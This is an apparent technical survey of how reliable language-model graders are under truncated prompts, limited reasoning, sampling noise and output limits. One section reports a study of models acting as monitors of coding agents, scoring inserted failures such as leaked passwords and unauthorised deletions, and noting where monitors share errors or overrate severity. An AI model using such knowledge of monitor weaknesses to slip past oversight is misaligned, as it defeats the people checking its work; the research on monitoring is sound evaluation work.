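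Changing the prompt's wording made little difference either. Composo, the company behind the study, uses a grader in production whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line changed paired discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556 and increased detections to 26%, from 13% with the line deleted. The false-alarm rate was 12% with all three prompts, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues treat as the most a working system could tolerate.

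Finally, they used GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by having a model read descriptions of the prompt's errors and rewrite it. In the most careful of three searches, GEPA's best rewrite of a prompt for checking individual facts gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but lost 2.3 points on 47 held-out consultations. Its best rewrite of a prompt for grading whole notes gained 0.4 points on the same 47, where a single run varies by about 6 points by chance.

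### Listing the facts before checking them

The remedy that helped was to replace the open question "Is anything missing?" with many narrow ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and rates the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
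3. The grader looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further call rechecks the absent ones.
4. The harness flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. Among the notes that lacked a critical fact, it flagged 39.7%. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly.

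The usual last step would be to average the verdicts into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On the held-out consultations, clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the coverage score caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

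Separate verdicts on each fact also improve detection of omissions more than the list of facts does. Giving an ordinary grader the list but asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler two-stage version of the pipeline that gives a verdict on each fact reached 0.786, so the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement.

| Grader | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Incomplete notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
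|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, asks about completeness, eight replies | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Best handwritten prompt, with eight examples | 0.639 | 0.754 | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| GEPA's prompt from its first search, no reasoning | 0.549 | 0.861 | 23.0% | 21.9% | $0.008 |
| The same GEPA prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Pipeline with a verdict on each fact | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

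The two GEPA rows show the same prompt before and after a rerun. In its first search, GEPA had found the same method by itself, with a winning prompt that told the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But every candidate in that search ran without reasoning and with the 1,024-token cap, so the grader had no room to follow the instruction. The prompt flagged clean notes almost as often as incomplete ones, so the search seemed to have failed.

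Fox and colleagues later reran the same prompt at high reasoning effort with a cap of 12,000 tokens. On the 47 held-out consultations, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669, a gain with a 95% interval of 0.059 to 0.189. In each of three runs, the grader also gave 45 or 46 of the 47 clean notes a perfect 10, so the harness could flag any note that scored below 10. On the full set, this rule caught more incomplete notes than the pipeline at about a tenth of the price, although it doesn't identify which fact is missing.

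The degradation was silent because every reply in the original search was readable and nothing in the scores indicated that a token limit was reducing the prompt's performance. More reasoning added 0.101 for a plain prompt but only 0.013 for the best handwritten one, a gain that could easily be zero. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the asymmetry widened. Fox and colleagues reran a prompt that GEPA had already selected, so their results don't show what a search with the larger budget would have found.

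Neither method comes close to solving the problem. Of the 57 notes that restated the missing fact elsewhere, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4. The pipeline is also poor at spotting invented content, because added material doesn't reduce the number of facts it finds, so it needs a second grader. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues reset the threshold only for the single prompt, which then caught 32.2% of the incomplete notes at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

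Composo sells evaluation tools, and the study recommends its own pipeline, though the prompts and most of the verdicts are public. The strongest human check covered only ten notes, all ones where the pipeline and the best ordinary grader disagreed. A physician compared the verdicts without knowing which system had produced them and sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician was one of the study's authors. No outside clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the benchmark would count as documentation failures.

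### Graders with an incomplete record

In the clinical study, the grader had all of the evidence but an incomplete text to judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested the opposite case, a complete answer with part of the evidence missing. The graders checked whether an answer cited an RFC that was still in force. RFCs are the technical standards of the internet, and newer ones sometimes replace older ones.

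For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old RFC. The graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In most conditions they also saw one line from a record of which documents were in force. When that line was correct, the graders caught nearly every wrong citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the line for 24 of the old RFCs read "in force".

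A wrong citation counted as caught only if the grader explained that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Otherwise, a grader that flags every old document would score very well. In a pilot, one open 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every old citation, even when the question was about a date before the replacement existed. To detect such shortcuts, the test includes correct answers about earlier dates and correct answers citing RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced.

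On the 24 affected citations, every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 catches to 1, GPT-5.5 from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and the open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. The graders accepted most of the missed answers without objection. The same drop occurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the record.

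The line "in force" is false, which is part of the problem, but catches also fell when the line read only that no replacement was recorded, which is true. Labelling the line as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, brought back most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms on updated RFCs returned along with the catches, and all of those that occurred without a record involved RFCs with nearly identical titles. The graders probably took the resemblance between two documents as a sign of replacement, so even 23 catches out of 24 may not reflect careful reading.

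The reply format is part of the reason graders seldom reported problems. In a later exploratory run, graders could also report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, and the other three graders rarely or never did. At least one grader therefore seems to have noticed a problem that it could not report directly in the original format.

### From removed facts to truncated prompts

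None of these studies cut a prompt the way a harness does, and how far their results apply to a harness depends on what it cuts.

If truncation cuts the answer, the grader has its reference material but an incomplete text to judge, as in the clinical study. The tendency to miss omissions probably carries over when the prompt asks an open question, such as whether the answer is good. It should matter less when the rubric lists the required points. Checking a requirement such as "The answer must name loan B" is the kind of narrow task that helped in the clinical study, so the grader has a good chance of noticing that the recommendation is absent. But it may then mark the answer as incorrect even though the harness, not the model, removed the text. To avoid this mistake, the grader has to recognise that the text was once there. A clinical grader doesn't need to do this, because a note that lacks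 a fact is deficient whatever the reason. None of the studies measured whether graders can recognise that text has been cut.

If the harness cuts the evidence, such as a transcript, a source document or an agent's log, the grader can't recover the missing part by listing the facts first. A grader that sees half a transcript will list only the facts in that half, and it may pass a note because the note contains all of them. It may also make the opposite mistake and treat a true statement as invented because the supporting passage was cut. This second error could well be common, since graders readily challenge content they can see, but that is speculation.

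The record-gap study is the closest evidence, but it differs from truncation in two ways. Its graders still had both RFCs in the prompt and could have inferred the replacement, whereas a truncated prompt may contain no other clue. But a truncated log has no line indicating that the missing part is fine, so a grader may be less confident that all is well.

A cut in mid-sentence might also be easier to notice than the gaps in these experiments, because it leaves a broken sentence that the grader can point to. Fox and colleagues kept only notes that still read naturally after the edit. Awkward reading contributed to 28 of the 55 rejections among complete removals and 29 of the 37 among partial ones. Their results therefore apply to gaps that leave no visible break in the text.

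Many cuts don't leave a sentence broken off, because Ollama, OpenAI's "auto" setting and Cohere's software can drop whole messages or passages. When a sentence does break off, it looks the same whether the harness cut it or the answering model reached its own output limit.

The size of the gap could matter too. Truncation usually removes one continuous block, while AbsenceBench removed scattered lines. When Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines, models did better when more were missing, perhaps because neighbouring gaps merge into longer ones that are easier to reconstruct. But reconstruction requires the original, which a grader doesn't have.

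Placeholders are the most promising idea to carry over. They can't help with clinical notes, because nobody knows in advance where a fact is missing, but a harness that shortens a prompt can record where it cut. It could insert a placeholder such as "the harness removed 6,200 tokens here", which would add only a few tokens. In AbsenceBench, placeholders helped models find the missing lines when they had a complete copy, but a grader would have to decide whether enough text remains for a fair grade. We don't know whether a placeholder would lead a grader to abstain, and it might make the grader too suspicious, as the warnings did in the record-gap study. Researchers could test this by giving a grader the same answers whole, cut between sentences, cut mid-sentence and cut with a placeholder, and counting how often it reports missing text in each case.

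## Grading with less reasoning and fewer repeated calls

Even with a complete prompt, a grader can still make mistakes if it has too little compute. Developers can spend grading compute either by letting the grader reason for longer before each verdict or by calling it several times on the same item and combining the verdicts. Both cost money, so both are obvious places to save, but the recorded verdict doesn't show whether either was cut back.

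### Ten tokens against 8,192

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest test of short verdicts. Two models each answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and 16 small open graders with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters marked the answers. Each grader received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. The short setting allowed 10 tokens, enough for the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". The long setting allowed up to 8,192 tokens, so the grader could explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. This made 64,824 judgments per grader in each setting. A program set the true labels by comparing each final answer with the correct one. The comparison covers 13 graders, because the other three always reason and would have used up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

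The table shows six of them. The first two columns of results pool all judgments, and the last two are plain averages over three question sets each.

| Grader | 10 tokens, all | 8,192 tokens, all | Mathematics, 10 → 8,192 | General reasoning, 10 → 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6% | 87.2% | 95.9% → 93.3% | 86.5% → 85.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 85.8% → 86.8% |
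| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 96.6% → 94.1% | 74.8% → 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | 94.1% → 92.0% | 83.4% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 95.9% → 94.4% | 58.7% → 80.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | 38.0% → 67.0% | 47.2% → 63.3% |

Phi-4 had the best score of all with 10 tokens and lost 2.4 points when it was free to reason, while Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.2. Laddha and colleagues explain the difference by subject. Short verdicts did better on mathematics for 8 of the 13 graders, and reasoning did better on general tasks for 8 of the 13. The overall figure can therefore mislead. Qwen3-4B's two totals are almost equal, but reasoning lowered its mathematics score by 2.6 points and raised its general-task score by 11.6.

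The strongest graders fit this account less well. For Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, reasoning changed accuracy on general tasks by less than one point. The graders that gained a lot on general tasks had done badly on them with 10 tokens, so reasoning may mostly compensate for a grader's weakness. About nine tenths of Phi-4's overall loss comes from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 90.3%. GSM-Plus and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text) together supply 64% of all judgments.

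Reasoning can hurt grading even when the task is as simple as comparing a number with the key. From an analysis of the errors, Laddha and colleagues conclude that a reasoning grader tends to follow the working in the answer, find the steps plausible and accept a wrong result. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-3B, which lost 10.5 points on GSM-Plus. Both prompts told the grader to ignore the working and look only at the final answer, but a grader that has to write an explanation has more opportunity to stray from that instruction.

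The labels may also contain errors. Nine configurations of the strongest graders scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag, and between 87.2% and 88.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The program may have misread the chosen option in some answers, which would put a ceiling on every grader's score. This is more likely than the explanation Laddha and colleagues give for the low HellaSwag scores, a lack of common sense, because the graders had the correct option in the prompt and different models rarely fail at such similar rates. The comparison between budgets is still useful, but the absolute scores are probably too low.

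The long setting changed the prompt as well as the token budget. For the Qwen3 models, it also switched on a built-in reasoning mode and replaced deterministic output with random sampling. The comparison is cleaner for Phi-4, Llama and Qwen2.5, where only the prompt and budget differ. No one tested budgets in between, so a few hundred tokens might have kept most of the gains.

The savings from short verdicts depend on how much a grader would otherwise write. Laddha and colleagues put the savings at a factor of nearly 800, but this is the ratio of the two caps and ignores the cost of the prompt. At the illustrative prices used earlier ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), a 1,000-token prompt with a 10-token verdict costs 0.21 cents. With 500 tokens of reasoning, it costs 0.7 cents, about three times as much. Only a grader that used the full cap of 8,192 tokens would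 cost 40 times as much.

### Graders without an answer key

The case for reasoning is much stronger when there is no correct answer to put in the prompt, as in many grading tasks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each model picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, and judged each pair in both orders. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, the same one that gained almost nothing overall in the previous test. The last column gives the average computation relative to a plain call without reasoning.

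| Qwen3-4B as grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| No reasoning, several replies combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| No reasoning, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| No reasoning, with a detailed rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
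| Reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points on the reasoning tasks (mathematics and code) and by almost as much on the hard chat pairs. Giving the grader a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered nearly half of the gain on the reasoning tasks without any reasoning by the grader. This probably explains much of the conflict with Laddha and colleagues' results. A grader with a reference answer only has to compare the responses with it, instead of working out which one is right.

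On safety, a detailed rubric beat reasoning by more than seven points and used less compute. The rubric defined a proper refusal, which depends on the developer's policy, and a grader can't deduce that policy by reasoning more. Reasoning also didn't make up for a lack of ability. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without reasoning, worse than guessing.

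Less reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter grader easier to sway. When the order of the two answers changed, it kept its verdict in 83% of cases without reasoning and 91% with it. When another model had padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 74% and 83%. But Laddha and colleagues found no consistent effect of reasoning length when they varied the graders' instructions, such as telling them to be strict, lenient or concerned with safety. With the longer reasoning budget, accuracy varied more between instructions for three graders and less for two. For Phi-4-mini, the spread rose from 1 point to 12, mainly because the grader rejected correct answers when told to be strict.

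Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, again without an answer key. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and factual knowledge. In the cases they examined, reasoning was useful when the grader had to check intermediate steps, redundant when the better answer was obvious, and harmful when the grader brought in irrelevant considerations. They also found that the benefit shrinks as models grow, because larger models already grade well without reasoning.

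### Monitors that must write a rationale

A test of much stronger models supports that last finding. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as monitors of coding agents. Apollo, a company that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, created 2,904 test sessions by taking real coding sessions and having a model insert a failure into each, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion. Each monitor read the whole session and scored the failure's severity from 1 to 10, once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to high.

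Apollo's main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the monitor ranks the sessions by severity in the same order as the reference labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Reasoning raised the small models' correlations by 0.06 to 0.09. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.69 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72. Most of the frontier models showed no clear gain. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and its scores moved an average of 0.12 points closer to the reference. GPT-5.5's scores moved 0.05 points closer, with no clear change in ranking, and reasoning cost an extra 10 cents per session. For two Gemini models, the comparison understates the effect of reasoning because users can't switch it off completely.

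Apollo suggests that the required output may have served the same purpose as reasoning, so this result doesn't show that a strong monitor can do without reasoning. Every monitor had to write a detailed, structured rationale, and it typically committed to a score only 60% to 80% of the way through the text. Average rationales ran from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters, so a monitor with reasoning "off" had still written between 700 and 2,200 characters about the session before it gave a score. Longer rationales did not go with better scores, which fits Apollo's view that structure matters rather than length. Asking for the score alone would settle the question, but Apollo doesn't report that test.

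The same explanation may apply to the clinical study, where reasoning helped a prompt whose original token cap left no room for written checks.

The reference labels are a second reason for caution. A pipeline of several models, which was given the inserted failure, produced them in multiple rounds of scoring and review. Apollo's staff agreed with the labels in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, but the test still rewards agreement with other language models. If reasoning helped a frontier monitor detect something the pipeline had missed, the improvement would count as an error. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely (0.93) than any monitor agreed with the labels (0.90 at best), so this scale may have little room left to show a gain.

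Sonnet 5 without reasoning is still a cheap option for overnight review of transcripts. It cost $0.19 per session and reached a correlation of 0.89, compared with $0.42 and 0.90 for Opus 4.8 with reasoning. A developer who wants to save money on a small monitor, however, would do better to keep the reasoning and save elsewhere.

### How many calls a stable verdict needs

The second way to use more compute is to repeat the call. Models normally choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same grader can therefore return different verdicts on the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* reported in 2025 that graders' scores varied so much between runs that they were "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

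Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many calls it takes to get past this noise. Two OpenAI graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of calls that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (calls for the most common verdict / all calls)

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other. Most verdicts rarely changed, while about a quarter of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples of the calls and checked how often their majority verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50.

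| Questions | Calls needed for a 90% match | Calls needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable ones (flip rate below 10%) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable ones (10% or more) | 15 | more than 50 |

The abstract gives 15 calls for the unstable questions right after the 95% figure for the average, but 15 is the number for a 90% match. A single call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time. If every question had had that same chance, a majority of three would have matched 95% of the time:

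3 × 0.866² − 2 × 0.866³ = 0.951

In fact it took 11 calls, because most of the disagreement is on questions where the grader is nearly evenly split. Extra calls on stable questions are mostly wasted, and a few extra calls on unstable ones help little.

These numbers give a rough idea of the scale and shouldn't be used as a rule. The study is small, both graders are older models from one company, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers similar in quality, which makes verdicts less stable than they would be on an ordinary test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between calls, so some flips may come from position bias. The study has no true labels, so a verdict that matches the 50-call majority is stable but could still be wrong.

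Scores from 1 to 10 were noisy too. Yagubyan found that repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so reaching ±0.3 takes 16 calls. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other.

A cheaper remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some randomness remains because of how providers batch requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found that verdicts varied at temperature 0 with a stronger grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to the smallest reasoning budget it accepts. Across ten runs on 50 items, a pair of runs disagreed on 6.4% of the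 items on average. All ten runs gave the same verdict on 80% of the items and picked the same overall winner.

Some developers don't set the grader's temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute called its grader without setting a temperature. The provider applied its default of 1.0, and borderline answers passed in one run and failed in the next.

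Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide how close a verdict is. A grader that would choose answer A in 55% of random samples may return A nearly every time at temperature 0, even though the item is as close as before. An evaluator who wants to know which verdicts are uncertain learns more from several calls at a normal temperature.

### What averaging can't remove

Repeated calls cancel random noise, but they do nothing about an error that the grader makes every time. If a grader's scores for an item are too high or too low by a fixed bias on average, and its calls are independent, then the average of n calls has an expected squared error of

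bias² + variance / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In one of Apollo's examples, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.4 Nano gave an 8 and described a worst case of maximum exposure. If it usually gives this case an 8, averaging a hundred calls would not bring the score closer to 2.

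Other models made different errors on the same session. GPT-5.5 gave a 7, Opus 4.8 a 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a 1, for an average of 3.7. Such differences are the argument for an ensemble, which combines verdicts from different graders. Apollo Research found that a second call to a different model worked better than a second call to the same model in almost all cases. Repeated calls to the same model helped small models somewhat and the largest ones very little, because the largest already gave steady scores.

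How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. For K graders whose errors have equal variance and the same correlation with each other, the errors of the average have the variance

(variance / K) × (1 + (K − 1) × correlation)

Laddha and colleagues use the same formula for juries that vote. With three graders whose errors are uncorrelated, the variance falls by 67%. At a correlation of 0.78, it falls by only 15%. Apollo measured correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of different Claude models, and of 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Part of the measured correlation could come from faulty reference labels, which make every accurate monitor look wrong in the same direction. But the best ensembles all combined models from different companies, which is consistent with the formula.

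The gains were still modest. The best single monitor had a rank correlation of 0.90, the best pair 0.91 and the best trio 0.92, and Apollo picked these combinations on the same data it used to score them, which inflates their results. The strongest trio it recommends costs $0.89 per session. For small budgets, Apollo suggests Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano at $0.044, both with reasoning on. Nano's tendency toward worst-case interpretations seems to matter less when its score is combined with another model's.

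Laddha and colleagues found that juries barely improved accuracy in their answer-key test. They tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best graders, and the best jury scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. They attribute the small gain to graders making the same mistakes. Wrong labels may also limit the gain, because a jury's correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong. Debate lowered accuracy from 87.8% for one copy of Qwen3-4B to 87.0% for three, partly because a copy with the right verdict often switched when the other two were wrong.

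In the Qwen3 results, combining several replies tripled the compute and raised the 4-billion-parameter grader's accuracy by 0.9 points on average. Reasoning raised it by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the compute. For a small grader without an answer key, a developer should therefore cut repeated calls before cutting reasoning.

### Dividing 100 calls among four items

If noise is concentrated in a few items, an equal number of calls for each is a poor use of the budget. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, propose a simple rule for graders that return scores. Each new call goes to the item with the largest value of

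variance of the item's scores / calls made so far

This ratio is the squared standard error of the item's average score. A call lowers it, so the rule keeps working on whichever average is currently the least certain. Saha and colleagues prove that the calls end up proportional to the variances, apart from rounding:

calls for item i = total calls × (variance of item i / sum of all variances)

Suppose a developer has 100 calls for four answers, A to D, whose scores have variances of 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 and 3.00. Each answer first gets one call, so the ratios equal the variances. Answer D has the highest ratio and gets the next call, which lowers its ratio from 3.00 to 1.50. Two more calls lower it to 0.75, which is below answer C's 0.80, so C gets the next call. The variances add up to 4, and after 100 calls the division is as follows.

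| Answer | Variance | Equal calls | Standard error | Calls by the rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 25 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.16 | 25 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 25 | 0.18 | 20 | 0.20 |
| D | 3.00 | 25 | 0.35 | 75 | 0.20 |

The largest standard error falls from 0.35 to 0.20. If every answer got the same number of calls, the developer would need 75 per answer, or 300 in all, to grade D as precisely.

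In exchange, A, B and C become less certain. The squared standard errors add up to 0.16 in both cases, and the two sums are equal for any set of variances. The rule therefore helps if every score has to be reliable, for instance because each one decides whether an answer goes into a training set, but it doesn't make the average score of a whole test more precise. The best division for the average makes the calls proportional to the standard deviations, a textbook result from survey sampling. Here that means about 6, 12, 28 and 54 calls, and it lowers the sum from 0.16 to 0.10.

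Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the practical version of the method starts by giving every item the same number of calls and estimating the variances from the scores. It then applies the rule with a deliberately high estimate of each variance, so that an item whose first few scores happened to agree doesn't lose its share of the calls too early.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers, which Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano had each scored 30 times on four qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They simulated new calls by drawing from the stored scores, and measured the error for the answer whose score was estimated least accurately. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, this error after 50,000 calls was 0.41 points with equal division and 0.27 with the adaptive method. With equal division, it was still 0.29 after 100,000 calls.

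They conclude that the method needs about half as many calls for the same error. This is fair for four of the eight combinations of grader and quality. In the other four, 50,000 calls allocated adaptively gave somewhat higher error than 100,000 allocated equally, though always lower error than 50,000 allocated equally.

The warm-up limits who can use the method. It took about 20 calls per answer in these experiments, which would use 80 of the 100 calls in the example with four answers. The proof would require a warm-up of about 385 calls per answer in this set-up, so its guarantee does not cover the good results reported here. Most evaluators call their grader once or a few times per item, and with so few calls the method is the same as equal division. They could still make three calls per item and add more only where the three disagree, although a grader that is consistently wrong would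 never trigger the extra calls.

A follow-up, *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026), extends the approach to several graders with different prices. For each item, the method weighs each grader's price against how much its scores vary, so a cheap specialised grader can score the items it grades consistently.

### Deciding which items get reasoning

Reasoning, too, is worth the extra tokens only on some items. Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a router that decides before grading whether a grader should reason about an item. To train it, they ran a grader with and without reasoning on tens of thousands of answer pairs with known preferences, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers and returns the probability of switching reasoning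 on.

Training looks for the router with the highest accuracy whose average cost stays within a budget. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on compute and raise it until the budget holds. Leaving out some refinements, the router then switches reasoning on if

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

Suppose a verdict without reasoning uses 1 unit of compute, a verdict with reasoning uses 5, and λ is 0.05. Reasoning is then worthwhile only where it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 20 percentage points. It might do that for a mathematical proof but would not for a question about the capital of France.

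On data similar to its training data, RACER matched or beat the accuracy of always reasoning with about half the compute. On three benchmarks it had not seen in training, it did better than using reasoning equally often but at random. With a budget of four times the compute of a verdict without reasoning, its accuracy was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for graders with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The best of three earlier routers scored about 0.6 to 1.1 points lower. Larger budgets soon stopped helping. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter grader, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.7% when the budget went from two to three times the compute of a verdict without reasoning, and stayed there at four times.

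Any router is vulnerable to differences between the items it was trained on and those it meets in use. With the 4-billion-parameter grader, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a plain verdict on one safety training set, but 4.7 times as many on a different kind of test set. A router trained on the first set can therefore exceed its token budget on the second. To reduce this risk, RACER gives extra weight in training to the items that use the most tokens and those the grader got wrong, in case both are more common in use. In this test, the version that was cautious about token use stayed within the budget but was less accurate than the version without that safeguard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution makes the router withhold reasoning from items that need it. The grader then returns a quick verdict on those items that looks the same as any other.

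## When reasoning is cut off before the verdict

An output limit can stop a grader in the middle of its reasoning. Most grading prompts ask for the verdict at the end, so a cut usually removes the verdict.

### Spending the whole limit on reasoning

The output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a grader can use all of it before reaching a verdict. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 2,000 tokens. On an easy item, the grader reasons for 900 tokens and writes a verdict of 50 tokens. On a hard item, it is still comparing two interest calculations when the software running the model stops it at token 2,000. The developer pays for 2,000 tokens and gets no verdict. Items that need long reasoning are the most likely to fail this way, so the missing verdicts aren't a random sample.

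OpenAI's interface gives "max_output_tokens" as the reason for such an incomplete response, whether the reply reached the output limit or filled the context window. The developer therefore can't tell from the reason alone whether to raise the limit or shorten the prompt. An older version of OpenAI's guide describes the equivalent signal in its Chat Completions interface, a finish reason of "length".

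According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can't see the reasoning tokens, so if the output is cut off during the reasoning, the parser receives an empty text. Together AI's *Reasoning* explains that the company, which hosts open models, returns the reasoning and the final answer in separate fields. There, the same failure would probably appear as a long trace (the text of the reasoning) beside an empty answer.

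Reports on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that a harness shouldn't rely on the status alone. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer who had set a limit of 200 tokens in September 2025 got a truncated response with the status "complete" and no reason given for the truncation. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer received signs of reasoning but never any text. The cause became clear only because every stalled response had used exactly 2,048 tokens, a default limit the developer hadn't known about. *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes empty replies without any error from an open model, which the user fixed by lowering the effort setting and raising the limit.

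These are individual reports, and the companies may have fixed some of the problems since. But they are a reason to add a simple check that treats a reply as cut off if it is empty or its token count equals the limit.

### How often models run out

The extreme case is the three models that always reason, which Laddha and colleagues left out of their ten-token test. With 8,192 tokens, one of the three, Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, returned a readable verdict in 98.3% of cases. The smallest Qwen3 model did so in 95.3%, down from 98.1% with ten tokens, so about 3,000 of its 64,824 long replies had no readable verdict. Laddha and colleagues don't give the causes, so some of these replies may have been complete but badly formatted.

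A model can run out of tokens before giving an answer even when the limit is very large. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models 32,768 tokens per request for reasoning and answer together. The models had to decide whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. This resembles checking an answer against a source, but it isn't grading. In 17 of 1,686 requests (1%), the model used all its tokens and never gave an answer.

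Eleven of the 17 failures came from the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters. Six of those occurred in the main test of 123 contracts, where each request asked for 17 labels, so the six unfinished replies left 102 labels missing. Zhang and colleagues counted all 102 as wrong.

In one set of 360 requests, the 9-billion-parameter model used roughly 7,000 tokens on average, less than a quarter of its limit, but still ran out three times. A developer who sets the limit based on average use will miss these cases. It is unclear whether the models would have finished with a higher limit or were repeating the same reasoning.

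Accuracy was still higher with reasoning in this set, even with the unfinished replies counted as wrong. It rose from 76.7% to 81.1% for the smaller model and from 74.2% to 82.5% for the larger one. But reasoning took 64 to 68 times as many output tokens. The temperature and the token limit also changed, so the gain may not come from reasoning alone.

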